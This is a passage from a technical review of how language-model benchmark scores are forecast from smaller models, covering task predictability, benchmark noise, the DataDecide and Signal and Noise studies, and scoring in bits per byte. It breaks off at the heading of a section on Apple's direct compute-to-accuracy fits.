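A task counts as predictable if accuracy rises as loss falls "without too much variation around the trend". The team fitted the exponential link from the original study to every task and reported R², the share of the variation in scores that the curve explains. But they sorted the tasks by eye, without a numerical threshold, arguing that researchers who disagree about particular cases would also disagree about formal criteria. Someone else looking at the same plots might therefore get a somewhat different count.

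The other 28 tasks fall into five groups. Of the examples below, CommonsenseQA is the team's own, and the rest come from the original study's plots or from other work.

- Inverse: accuracy falls as loss improves. NeQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with a negation added, became known for this through a contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize. The exponential link can only rise or stay flat as loss falls, so its best fit to a steady decline is a horizontal line, and the forecast comes out too high.
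- Non-monotonic: accuracy changes direction, as it does on CommonsenseQA in this data. If every ladder model lies on one side of the turn, the fit can look excellent and the forecast can still point the wrong way.
- Noisy: accuracy rises, but with a lot of scatter. OpenBookQA scores fluctuated like this in the OLMo 2 ladder. A forecast will probably get the direction right, but dropping one model from the fit may move it by many points.
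- Trendless: accuracy is flat, or too noisy to show any trend. MathQA stayed around chance in the original study. The forecast is no progress, which is correct until a target model is good enough to start solving the problems.
- Breakthrough: accuracy is flat, rises abruptly and then levels off, roughly as on the BIG-bench task about computer-science algorithms. A ladder that stops before the rise gives no warning of it. If the ladder stops partway up, the exponential link tends to overshoot, because it doesn't level off at low loss.

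### How the validation text can reverse a comparison

Lourie and colleagues also argue that a trend depends on the text used to measure general loss. Their main example compares the HellaSwag and CoQA scores of models trained on C4 with those of models trained on RedPajama. In CoQA, the model answers a series of questions about a passage. The team plotted the same scores against loss on C4 and then against loss on code in 100 programming languages. The table shows which models appear better at a given loss.

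| Benchmark | Loss measured on C4 | Loss measured on code |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | No difference | C4-trained models, by a wide margin |
| CoQA | RedPajama-trained models | C4-trained models |

No model's score changes between the two columns. The likely explanation is that RedPajama includes source code while C4 has very little, so a model trained on C4 must be larger or train longer to reach the same loss on code. Of two models with equal code loss, the one trained on C4 will usually be better at modeling English and so do better on CoQA.

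This is a good argument against comparing training datasets by general loss, but a much weaker one against forecasting. A developer who uses one dataset throughout has only one of the two curves, and changing the validation text mostly stretches or shifts that curve. Gadre and colleagues fitted a separate link for each training dataset, so the reversal doesn't affect their forecasts.

### The same benchmark in two studies

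The team made a second comparison using DataDecide, a collection of models described in the next section. They measured loss on C4 for 200 checkpoints, which cover five model sizes from 20 million to 1 billion parameters, five training datasets and eight points in training. Ten benchmarks appear in both studies, and the team highlights three whose trends differ.

The clearest case is CommonsenseQA, where accuracy is non-monotonic in the original study but follows a clean curve in DataDecide. MMLU accuracy rises in both, but with very different amounts of noise and differently shaped curves. BoolQ looks trendless in DataDecide, which the team attributes to the narrow range of losses among those models. A trend is easier to see with a wider range, as in the original study.

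The two studies differ in architecture, prompts, number of worked examples and sometimes answer format. The original study's version of CommonsenseQA also has fewer answer options, which raises the chance level. Because these all changed at once, the comparison can't show what made CommonsenseQA irregular. For some benchmarks, answer format alone could determine whether the trend is smooth, as it did for MMLU on the OLMo 2 ladder.

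Sometimes the cause is an error in the evaluation software. The software used in at least some of the original experiments had incorrect answer labels for Social IQa, so Lourie and colleagues left that benchmark out of their analysis.

Training settings may also matter. In *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with a cosine learning-rate schedule always scored lower on GSM8K than models trained with a constant rate at the same training loss. Bhagia and colleagues had seen no such gap between intermediate and final checkpoints on their eight benchmarks, but they measured task loss rather than training loss.

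### How much depends on the choice of models and tasks

The 39% figure describes how well curves fit. Lourie and colleagues did not hold back the large models and test predictions for them, and a close fit doesn't guarantee a good forecast, as the ARC-Challenge results for OLMo 2 showed. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) cites the reanalysis as showing that only a minority of downstream scaling laws extrapolate reliably, but the reanalysis did not test extrapolation.

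Model size probably explains much of the irregularity. Nearly all the models in the original study are tiny, and many of the tasks are too hard for them. MMLU accuracy was close to chance there, but the OLMo 2 ladder, which used larger models and ranked classification, predicted it to within a point. Accuracy that falls with scale can also rise again in larger models. When Google tested its PaLM models, with up to 540 billion parameters, on eleven Inverse Scaling Prize tasks, accuracy fell and then rose on six, rose throughout on one and kept falling on only four.

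Some of the tests are also very short. BIG-bench's Novel Concepts task has 32 questions, so each question is worth 3 points, and the standard error of a 50% score is almost 9 points. An error that large could make a smooth trend look noisy or absent. *Signal and Noise* (2025) reports that noisier tasks also have larger forecasting errors, which the next section examines.

The linear criterion matters less than its name suggests. In their first version, Lourie and colleagues described the 39% as tasks with a close fit to "linear scaling laws", and in the published version as tasks with "predictable scaling". Linear here means linear after some transformation of loss and accuracy. A sigmoid with chance level g also qualifies, since it can be rewritten as

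log((Acc − g)/(1 − Acc)) = −k(L − L₀)

which is a straight line in L. The first version even describes the breakthrough tasks as better fitted by a sigmoid. A two-stage forecast with a sigmoid link might therefore handle some of them, provided that the ladder reaches the steep part. Near chance the left-hand side is mostly noise, so a ladder that stays there can't determine k or L₀. A better formula wouldn't rescue the noisy and trendless tasks either.

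The reanalysis also covers the 29 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had excluded from their main average because small models did too poorly on them. Their method forecast averages, and they had warned that individual tasks were much noisier, so the 39% is not a fair measure of it. Still, their selection rule doesn't separate predictable tasks from unpredictable ones. CommonsenseQA passed the rule even though its trend is non-monotonic, so at most 16 of the 17 selected tasks can be predictable, and at least two of the 18 predictable tasks must be among those they excluded.

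I think the 39% shows the risk of forecasting with an arbitrary benchmark and a set of mostly tiny models, but it doesn't estimate how often a forecast will fail for a benchmark that a developer has already checked.

### Later work

In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) most directly challenge the view that benchmark performance cannot be predicted reliably. They fit accuracy directly to compute for models of up to 17 billion parameters and find that a simple power law describes several popular benchmarks. This result and the findings of unreliable prediction can both be true, since Apple's models are larger and popular benchmarks are not a random sample of tasks.

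*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up involving all three members of the original team, again found that some tasks improve steadily, some level off and some get worse. But on its 66 tasks, logistic curves had an average error of only 3.6 percentage points, and a neural network trained on other models' results reduced it to 2.0. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) traces many failures to small models that score near zero, which a later section discusses.

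The small models may also have been badly tuned. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters with many combinations of settings. They saw no scaling law for loss with 4 combinations per model size, and got an accurate one only with 256. They suggest that this difficulty carries over to benchmark forecasts and gets worse there.

I doubt that tuning explains much of the 39%, though. The same paper assumes that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same capabilities. If so, a badly tuned model has a higher loss and a correspondingly lower score, so it stays on the same curve. Poor tuning would then worsen the prediction of loss from compute, but the reanalysis is about predicting accuracy from loss.

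### Forecasting groups of questions

A benchmark's overall accuracy can also change irregularly because its questions follow different trends. Wu and Lo (2024) sorted questions by difficulty and found that, as models grow, accuracy on hard questions can fall and then rise, while accuracy on easy ones rises, falls and rises again. At first these trends offset each other, so overall accuracy stays flat. It rises sharply once accuracy on the easy questions starts to improve again.

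Xu and colleagues, at ByteDance, built a forecasting method on the idea that questions scale differently. They used eight small models, the smallest with 122 million parameters, to forecast a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same data mix:

1. Sample 100 answers to every question from each small model, and record the share that are correct. Each question then has a list of eight pass rates, ordered by model size.
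2. Group questions with similar lists, with at least ten questions per group, and set aside those that fit nowhere.
3. Fit a curve from compute to accuracy for each group, and drop the groups that barely improve or whose fitted ceiling is too low.
4. Extrapolate the remaining groups and average them, weighted by size.
5. Convert this average into a score on the whole benchmark, with a smooth curve calibrated on existing models.

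The curve in step 3 is

Acc(C) = g + (1 − g)·exp(−aC^(−b) − c)

where g is the accuracy from guessing, a and b control how accuracy grows with compute, and c limits how high it can go. It comes from assuming that the loss on the correct answer follows a power law in compute and that the chance of giving that answer is e^(−loss).

Grouping matters because converting an average loss to accuracy gives the wrong result when the questions' losses differ widely. Suppose one question has a loss of 0.1 nats and another has 3.0. Their probabilities of a correct answer are 90% and 5%, which average 48%, but the average loss of 1.55 would give 21%. If the questions in a group have similar losses, the two calculations give nearly the same result.

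These are the absolute errors for the 70-billion-parameter model on eight benchmarks, including GSM8K, BBH and a harder version of MMLU:

| Method | Mean error (points) | Largest error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| General loss, then accuracy | 5.29 | 9.39 |
| Whole benchmark directly from compute | 3.10 | 6.00 |
| Groups of questions | 1.55 | 2.68 |

More than half of the improvement over the loss-based forecast came from dropping loss, since fitting whole benchmarks directly to compute reduced the mean error to 3.10 points. The rest depends heavily on how the questions are grouped. With four other clustering algorithms, the mean error was between 2.5 and 3.4 points, about the same as with no groups. The team's preferred algorithm did best on the model being forecast, so its mean error would probably be higher than 1.55 points for a new model.

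Step 5 of the method can also rely on outside models such as Qwen2-72B, which is about as large as the target, much as Meta used Llama 2. For a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only some of its parameters for each token, the team reused groups derived from ordinary models. The mean error rose to 3.11 points, and the largest error, on a programming benchmark, rose to 8.11. Direct fits to compute had a mean error of 3.95 points for the same model.

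### What a developer can check beforehand

The evidence links several traits to predictable benchmarks, and a developer can check all of these with the ladder alone.

| Trait | Check before training the target |
|---|---|
| The ladder reaches the rising part of the curve | Compare scores with chance level, in the format planned for the target |
| Low noise, usually from many questions | Count the questions, and see how far scores move between neighboring checkpoints |
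| Steady improvement over a wide range of loss | Forecast the largest ladder models from the smaller ones |
| Questions that improve in similar ways | Compare pass rates on individual questions across model sizes |
| An unchanged test | Fix the prompt, worked examples, options and answer labels |

These checks are better at ruling a benchmark out than at guaranteeing a good forecast. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose steadily enough for Bhagia and colleagues to keep the benchmark, but it had their largest prediction error. No ladder can show whether accuracy will change direction or level off at a larger scale. Nor can it show whether the target model will put more probability on particular wrong options, which Schaeffer and colleagues identified as a main obstacle to prediction. An existing larger model can provide some evidence on these points if its training data and test setup are close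 enough to the target's.

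## Benchmark noise: the DataDecide and Signal and Noise experiments

A model's benchmark score depends partly on chance. Retraining the model with a different random seed, or testing it a thousand training steps earlier, slightly changes the score and any curve fitted to it. Three studies from Ai2 measured these fluctuations and compared them with forecast errors.

### Questions, checkpoints and seeds

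A benchmark contains only some of the questions its makers could have written, so a model's measured accuracy has a standard error. For the 7B OLMo 2 model, the standard error calculated earlier is about 2.2 percentage points on OpenBookQA, which has 500 questions, and 0.4 points on MMLU, which has 14,042.

Part of this error doesn't affect a forecast, because the ladder models and the target answer the same questions. If the 500 questions happen to be easy, they are easy for every model. But each model has borderline questions, where two options have nearly equal loss and a small change in its parameters can flip the answer.

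Bhagia and colleagues measured this variation over the last 10 checkpoints of the longest 1.3-billion-parameter run in the OLMo 2 ladder. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.95 points on OpenBookQA, or about 5 questions, and 0.10 points on MMLU, or about 14 questions. MMLU has 28 times as many questions, which by itself should make its standard deviation about 5 times smaller, but it was about 9 times smaller.

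But a larger test can be noisier than a smaller one. *Signal and Noise* includes about 30,000 questions that a language model wrote with a method called AutoBencher, and scores on them varied more between checkpoints than scores on a sample of just 300 questions from ARC-Easy. This is probably because one change in the parameters can push many answers the same way. The variance of a score on n questions is then roughly v/n + c, where v is the variation that is independent from question to question and c is the variation that questions share. Adding questions reduces only the first term. For some benchmarks in the study, the benefit of more questions was already shrinking after about 1,000.

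A random seed determines a model's initial parameters and the order in which it sees its training data. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about a billion parameters three times each, with a different seed each time. For some training datasets, the standard deviation between these runs was as high as 2 points on most benchmarks. That is large compared with the variation between checkpoints in the OLMo 2 ladder.

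Measuring seed variation takes a lot of compute, so *Signal and Noise* tested whether variation between the last checkpoints of a single run could substitute for it. The experiment used 20 models of about a billion parameters, ten that differed only in their initial parameters and ten that differed only in data order. Averaging the last checkpoints of each run left mainly the differences between runs. Benchmarks that varied more between the last checkpoints of one run also varied more between runs, with an R² of 0.82 for initial parameters and 0.86 for data order.

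A developer can therefore identify noisy benchmarks from a single run. Variation between checkpoints and variation between seeds may still differ in size. If they are independent, their variances add. For example, a checkpoint standard deviation of 1 point and a seed standard deviation of 2 points combine to √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2 points, so removing all of the checkpoint variation would only reduce the total to 2 points.

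General loss is much steadier than any of these scores. Min (*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on three separate samples of a billion tokens, at several batch sizes. The standard deviation of validation loss across samples was at most 0.1% of the loss. In the OLMo 2 ladder run, the standard deviation of task loss between checkpoints ranged from 0.09% on HellaSwag to 1.76% on BoolQ. These are different kinds of variation, but the comparison fits the earlier finding that general loss is easier to extrapolate than task loss.

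### Does noise in the ladder predict forecast error?

Bhagia and colleagues suggested that a developer could use checkpoint noise as a warning that a forecast may be unreliable. They compared the noise in the ladder run's task loss with the errors of their forecasts for the 7B model. They included BoolQ and Winogrande, which they had dropped from the main forecasts.

| Benchmark | Standard deviation of task loss (bits per byte) | Second-stage error | Error of full forecast |
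|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande | 0.0115 | 23.7% | 8.9% |
| BoolQ | 0.0068 | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.0056 | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.0047 | 8.2% | 10.6% |
| ARC-Easy | 0.0045 | 4.5% | 9.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.0037 | 7.6% | 16.9% |
| MMLU | 0.0026 | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Social IQa | 0.0024 | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| PIQA | 0.0019 | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| HellaSwag | 0.0007 | 1.1% | 1.4% |

The errors are relative. The second-stage error is the error when the sigmoid is applied to the target's actual task loss. The team found a correlation of 0.82 between this error and the noise, and called the correlation strong.

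Recomputing the correlation from the table also gives 0.82, but most of it comes from Winogrande, which has the noisiest loss and by far the largest second-stage error. Without Winogrande, the correlation drops to 0.33. With nine data points, a correlation at least that far from zero would occur by chance more than a third of the time.

The developer's final error also differs from the second-stage error, because the developer has to predict the target's loss before knowing its actual value. The correlation between noise and the error of the full forecast is only 0.32 over all ten benchmarks. It is 0.54 over the eight that the team forecast, but with so few points, that could also be chance.

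The claim that noise predicts forecast error is therefore much weaker than the figure of 0.82 suggests. In the table, low noise went with small errors, but the amount of noise was a poor guide to how large the error would be. The four benchmarks with the least noise all had full-forecast errors of 2% or less, while errors on the six noisier ones ranged from 1.8% on BoolQ to 16.9% on ARC-Challenge.

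Noise in task loss should matter most for the first stage, which fits five constants to sixteen noisy losses. The published figures give some support for this. The correlation between noise and first-stage error, both expressed as percentages of the loss, is 0.65, and it doesn't depend on BoolQ, the noisiest benchmark by this measure. But several pairs of columns could be compared, so this one correlation is only weak evidence.

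### DataDecide: choosing among 25 training datasets

A developer choosing between two training datasets needs to know which will give the better model. A forecast can be several points off and still identify the better dataset. Magnusson and colleagues built a collection of models to test how often small experiments lead to the right choice.

DataDecide used 25 datasets prepared from public sources such as C4, FineWeb, RefinedWeb, Dolma and DCLM. Some are complete collections, and others are mixtures or filtered versions, such as Dolma without its code. On each dataset, DataDecide trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to about a billion parameters, with three seeds per size. That makes 1,050 models, all with about 100 training tokens per parameter. At sizes below a billion parameters, the runs with the second and third seeds were stopped early to save compute.

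The billion-parameter models are the targets. The better of two datasets is the one with the higher average score over three seeds at that size. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs for which the prediction picks the right winner:

decision accuracy = (number of pairs with the same predicted and actual order) / (number of pairs)

The 25 datasets form 300 pairs, and guessing would get half of them right. Some pairs are close to a tie even at the target size, so 100% isn't realistic.

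The simplest method is to train one small model on each dataset and assume that the datasets will rank in the same order at the target size. On the average of ten multiple-choice benchmarks in ranked classification, models with 150 million parameters, each using about 2% of a target model's compute, put about 80% of the pairs of datasets in the right order. This share, called decision accuracy, rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the compute. Partly trained models did as well as fully trained ones with the same compute.

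Benchmarks differed greatly in how much compute it took to predict the ranking. On ARC-Easy, models with a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute were enough. HellaSwag needed much more, and on BoolQ only the target runs' own earlier checkpoints did better than guessing.

### Whether forecasts chose better than ranking

Ranking datasets at one model size will pick the wrong one if dataset A is better for small models but B improves faster with scale. A two-stage forecast could in principle detect this, because it fits a separate curve to each dataset.

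Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of the method. The default version uses the three-constant L(C) for its first stage and the four-constant sigmoid for its second. They fitted the curves to many different ranges of model sizes and counted the training compute of every model in each fit. The best forecasts only matched the decision accuracy that ranking achieved with the same compute.

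The forecasts were not very accurate either, considering how little they had to extrapolate. These are the average errors when the fit included every size except the target's:

| Version | Relative error | Absolute error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Default, plus an artificial point at zero loss, without early checkpoints | 5.6% | 2.6 |
| Default | 6.5% | 3.1 |
| First stage without the floor E | 6.5% | 3.2 |
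| Single formula from size and data to accuracy | 42.8% | 17.4 |
| Single formula from compute to accuracy | 42.9% | 42.3 |
| First stage from size and data, L(N, D) | 230.8% | 65.4 |

The largest model in these fits used nearly half as much compute as the target, and all the models in the ladder together used about four-fifths as much. The default forecast was still 3.1 points off on average.

L(N, D) fails in the last row mainly because every DataDecide model has the same ratio of tokens to parameters. The formula worked on several benchmarks for OLMo 2, but as noted for that ladder, it needs models with different ratios. Without them, its five constants are poorly constrained, and small fluctuations in the losses can change the extrapolation enormously.

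A milder version of this problem affects every forecast. Suppose a developer measures a score at two levels of compute, ten times apart, and extends the straight line through them by another factor of ten. The forecast is 2y₂ − y₁. If each measurement has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the forecast's standard deviation is √(4 + 1)·σ, or 2.2σ. Extending the line by a factor of 100 makes it 3.6σ. Ranking at one size keeps the error at σ but ignores any difference in slope. Forecasting is better only if the slopes differ enough to outweigh the extra noise.

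Noise reduces decision accuracy in a way that is easy to calculate in a simple case. If two datasets differ by a true gap δ and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, then

P(right order) = Φ(δ/(σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap of 2 points with an error of 1 point gives the right order 92% of the time. If the error is 2 points, that drops to 76%. Errors that both forecasts share cancel out, which is why a forecast can have a large absolute error and still rank datasets well.

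These results come from target models with about a billion parameters. The test would miss crossings between datasets' curves that occur only at much larger scales, so ranking datasets by small-model results may work less well for a developer planning a much larger model. DataDecide also reports that trends crossed frequently, although real crossings were hard to tell from noise.

Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2025), in *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)*, used two-stage forecasts for exactly this purpose. They wanted to compare their own web dataset with DCLM at sizes they had not trained. Their ladder ran from 20 million to 1 billion parameters, and they predicted the following average accuracies for models with 1.5 billion:

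| Dataset | Forecast without calibration | Forecast with calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Blu-WERP | 66.2% | 56.4% |
| DCLM | 64.7% | 54.1% |

Calibration here means giving the 1-billion-parameter result extra weight in the second stage. It moved both forecasts by about 10 points, several times the gap between the datasets. The 1-billion-parameter models had scored about 54% and 52%, so the uncalibrated forecasts implied an implausible gain of more than 12 points from 2.25 times the compute.

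Both columns gave the same order as the results at 1 billion parameters, where the gap was already about 2 points. The forecasts therefore supported the same choice as a simple ranking. Gowtham and colleagues extended the curves to 7 billion parameters and predicted a growing lead for their dataset, but they trained no model above 1 billion to check this.

### Signal and noise

Magnusson and colleagues noticed that a benchmark could have high decision accuracy either because scores varied little between seeds, as on MMLU, or because the datasets produced widely different scores, as on ARC-Easy. *Signal and Noise* turns this observation into a measurement.

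Noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last n checkpoints, divided by their mean:

noise = √(Σ(mᵢ − m̄)²/(n − 1)) / m̄

Signal is the difference between the best and the worst model in a group trained with similar compute, divided by the group's mean score:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score

The signal-to-noise ratio is the signal divided by the noise. Dividing both by a mean makes it possible to compare accuracy with measures in other units, such as bits per byte.

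On GSM8K, for example, the published noise for the 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model is 0.153, and the signal among open models with similar training compute is 0.587, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 3.8. If the models averaged 10% on this test, the best and the worst would be 5.9 points apart, while one model's score would fluctuate with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A comparison between two models in the middle of that group would be close to meaningless. At 7 billion parameters, the signal is smaller, at 0.434, but the noise is only 0.053, so the ratio rises to 8.2.

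The full study covers 30 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and code. Its 465 models include 225 from DataDecide, the OLMo 2 ladder with additional sizes and training lengths, 73 open models from other developers, and the last 30 checkpoints of each of four OLMo 2 models. The table gives the signal-to-noise ratios at the four OLMo 2 sizes for some of the benchmarks. MBPP is a set of short programming problems.

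| Benchmark | 1.5B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 39.8 | 23.9 | 17.8 | 8.2 |
| MMLU | 14.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 9.4 | 5.9 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 4.8 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| GSM8K | 3.8 | 8.2 | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| MBPP | 0.9 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 3.6 |

HellaSwag becomes less informative as models get better, because their scores bunch together near the top. MBPP is useless at the smallest model size but reasonably informative at 7 billion parameters. A developer therefore needs to calculate the signal-to-noise ratio at the scale of the planned experiment.

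The exact values are somewhat uncertain. The range between the best and worst models depends on how many models are in the group and whether one is an outlier. Some groups have only about eight models, which differ in architecture and training as well as data. The noise estimate also needs enough checkpoints. Using the OLMo 2 7B model, the team found that five checkpoints usually give the right order of magnitude, but getting within 20% takes about 20 for most benchmarks.

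To measure decision accuracy, *Signal and Noise* used the DataDecide models with 60 to 750 million parameters to predict the ranking of the billion-parameter models. Across benchmarks, the correlation between the signal-to-noise ratio and decision accuracy was 0.79. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted decision accuracy well. The paper chose its measure of signal from more than 20 candidates because it gave the highest correlation, but using the relative standard deviation instead gives almost the same result.

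*Signal and Noise* compared the noise in the last 30 checkpoints of the 13B target model with the relative error of the two-stage forecast. The correlation over 30 benchmarks was 0.65, so noise accounts for about 43% of the variation in error.

Even that figure may overstate the role of noise. Relative error and relative noise are both divided by the target's score, so a low score inflates both. Suppose the forecast misses by 3 points on two benchmarks, and the checkpoint standard deviation is 1 point on each. If the model scores 90% on one and 10% on the other, the relative errors are 3.3% and 30%, and the relative noise is 1.1% and 10%. The two relative measures rise together even though the error and noise in points are the same on both benchmarks. Several of the mathematics and code benchmarks have low scores and very large relative errors, so some of the correlation could come from this.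 A developer also can't measure the target model's noise until it has been trained, and would have to use a ladder model's noise instead.

### Averaging checkpoints

The remedy that needs the least compute is to average a model's score over its last few checkpoints. If the checkpoints' scores fluctuate independently, averaging five of them divides the noise by √5.

*Signal and Noise* tested checkpoint averaging by using 60-million-parameter models to predict the ranking of the billion-parameter models, with task loss in bits per byte as the score. Averaging over checkpoints at both sizes raised decision accuracy on the 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3%. On individual benchmarks, decision accuracy changed by less than 2 points and sometimes fell. Averaging also helped predict which models would be better at the end of training from comparisons made partway through.

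The effect on forecasts of the 13B model was much less consistent. Using averages for the ladder models reduced the error or left it unchanged on 20 of the 30 benchmarks. The error fell from 7.5 points to 3.9 on GSM8K and from 17.4 to 1.8 on a 500-question set of harder mathematics problems. On ARC-Challenge it fell only from 8.44 to 8.43. On one harder variant of GSM8K it rose from 27 points to 84, which suggests that the fit was already unstable there.

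### Dropping noisy subtasks

Signal and Noise calculated a signal-to-noise ratio for each of MMLU's 57 subjects, then built smaller versions of the test by adding subjects from the highest ratio to the lowest. A version with 16 subjects had a higher ratio than the full test, and its decision accuracy was 2.6 percentage points higher. For the AutoBencher questions, six subtasks were enough for a gain of 5 points.

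The team suggested that a low ratio might also indicate that a subject has bad questions. An earlier review had found errors in at least 5% of the questions in 20 MMLU subjects, and 10 of these were among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios. This overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because about 7 subjects would appear on both lists by chance, and 10 or more would do so about 8% of the time.

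Dropping subjects also changes what the test measures. A 16-subject version may be better for choosing a dataset, but a developer who needs to forecast the published MMLU score still has to predict accuracy across all 57 subjects. The selected subjects also need to be checked on other models, because some will have a high signal-to-noise ratio by luck.

The same applies to averages over whole benchmarks. Gadre and colleagues got steadier forecasts by averaging, but one noisy benchmark can make the whole average noisy. At the 13B scale, TriviaQA alone has a signal-to-noise ratio of 60, while an average over several benchmarks with written answers, including TriviaQA, has a ratio of 4.

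### Scoring in bits per byte

The largest gains came from replacing accuracy with task loss in bits per byte. A small model that solves almost no programming problems can still assign a higher probability to correct programs than another small model does, and accuracy misses that difference. These are the results for individual benchmarks, where decision accuracy is for using 150-million-parameter models to predict the order of the billion-parameter ones:

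| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89% | 92% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74% | 95% |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83% | 95% |
| Social IQa | 5.5 | 48.0 | 55% | 80% |
| CommonsenseQA | 5.5 | 41.9 | 69% | 66% |
| BoolQ | 1.5 | 64.8 | 48% | 62% |
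| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
| MBPP | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 95% |

Across all benchmarks, bits per byte improved decision accuracy in 90% of cases and reduced the relative error of forecasts for the 13B model in 73%. On ARC-Challenge, that error fell from 9.7% to 2.1%.

Min saw the same advantage when studying how batch size affects models that train repeatedly on the same data. Validation loss was lowest at an intermediate batch size. Bits per byte on eight benchmarks often showed the same smooth, U-shaped curve, while accuracy fluctuated much more.

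But using bits per byte partly changes what is being predicted. *Signal and Noise* scores the large models in bits per byte too, so the table shows how well small models predict the order of large models by loss, not by accuracy. Similarly, a forecast of bits per byte avoids the second stage's errors because it stops at the first stage and never predicts accuracy.

Magnusson and colleagues ran the more demanding test. They ranked datasets by the probability that small models assigned to correct answers, then compared this ranking with the ranking by large models' accuracy. Decision accuracy rose from near chance to about 80% on two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. On GSM8K and another mathematics benchmark, it stayed near chance and exceeded 80% only when they also scored the large models by probability. So the improvement on GSM8K in the table doesn't mean that small models can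 be used to predict which dataset will lead to more correct solutions.

Ai2 applied these findings in the evaluation suite for Olmo 3, the model family that followed OLMo 2. Ai2 averaged scores across groups of related benchmarks, scored small models in bits per byte, and removed or enlarged benchmarks that were too noisy.

### Noise or the wrong formula

Random noise and a wrong formula can produce errors of the same size. Averaging and extra runs reduce the effect of noise. If the formula has the wrong shape, they only make its fitted parameters more precise, and correcting the error requires a different formula.

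The forecasts for the 13B model in *Signal and Noise* make it possible to partly separate the two. The next table compares the relative error of each forecast with the noise in the target's last checkpoints. The ratios in the last column are for the forecasts without averaging.

| Benchmark | Forecast error | Forecast error with averaged ladder checkpoints | Noise of the 13B model | Error divided by noise |
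|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social IQa | 0.8% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.2% | 5.2% | 2.0% | 3.1 |
| GSM8K | 20.6% | 10.6% | 3.7% | 5.6 |
| MMLU | 3.3% | 3.4% | 0.6% | 5.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 13.0% | 13.0% | 1.4% | 9.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 13 |

On the first three benchmarks, the error is about as small as it could be. Even a perfect formula would miss a single noisy checkpoint by about 0.8 standard deviations on average. If another method came closer to the actual score on one of these benchmarks, it would probably be by chance, so comparing methods on them would require several targets.

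The GSM8K error is much larger than the noise in the target, but averaging the ladder's checkpoints halved the error, so noise in the small models had evidently distorted the fit.

On the two ARC benchmarks, noise between checkpoints explains almost none of the prediction error. The errors are 9 and 13 times the target's noise, and averaging the ladder's checkpoints did not change them. The MMLU error is smaller but follows the same pattern. The more likely cause is a wrong formula or a change in the relationship between loss and accuracy at larger scale.

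Random seeds are the main reason for doubt, because averaging the checkpoints of one run can't remove the effect of its seed, and the OLMo 2 ladder has only one run for each combination of model size and training length. For seeds to cause the ARC errors, though, their effects in many separate runs would have had to shift the curve in the same direction, or the fit would have had to magnify the effects in a few runs. The Delphi forecasts for GSM8K, discussed in a later section, include a test of extra seeds.

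Small models can rank training datasets wrongly even on a benchmark with little noise. Measured in bits per byte, BoolQ has a signal-to-noise ratio of 65, one of the highest in the study, yet small models put only 62% of the dataset pairs in the right order. For CommonsenseQA, the ratio is 42 and small models order 66% of the pairs correctly. Because there is so little noise between checkpoints, the order of the datasets probably changes as models grow. Averaging results at one model size would not fix that, but a forecast that captured how quickly performance improves with scale on each dataset could.

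Before training the target model, a developer can simulate the effect of noise on the forecast by adding random errors of the measured size to the ladder's losses and scores, refitting both stages, and repeating this a few hundred times. If the forecasts are spread over 10 points, the ladder is too noisy or the formula has too many constants for it. A narrow spread rules out noise as the problem, but the formula could still be wrong, because every refit uses the same one.

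## Fitting accuracy to compute directly: Apple's 130 training runs

A wrong formula in either stage can make a two-stage forecast inaccurate, so using a single formula may help. Krajewski and colleagues leave out loss and fit each benchmark's accuracy directly to training compute. In their comparison, the error was about a third of that from two-stage fits. A year earlier, Bhagia and colleagues had tried a single formula on the OLMo 2 ladder and concluded that two stages were more robust.

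### The runs and the benchmarks

The Apple team trained 130 models on a mix of 75% web text, 15% code and 10% mathematical reasoning. The largest has 17.6 billion parameters and was trained on 357 billion tokens, using 3.8 × 10^22 FLOPs. The runs cover five ratios of tokens to parameters, from 10 to 160, but the main results use only models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so a formula based on compute alone loses no information.

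Six of the twelve benchmarks are multiple-choice: the two ARC sets, HellaSwag, PIQA, Winogrande and SciQ (science questions). The other six require the model to produce the answer itself: LAMBADA, GSM8K, two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and WebQS) and two programming tests (HumanEval and LBPP). A direct fit is convenient for programming tests because many programs can be correct, and it isn't obvious which text to measure task loss on.

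### A power law for the logarithm of accuracy

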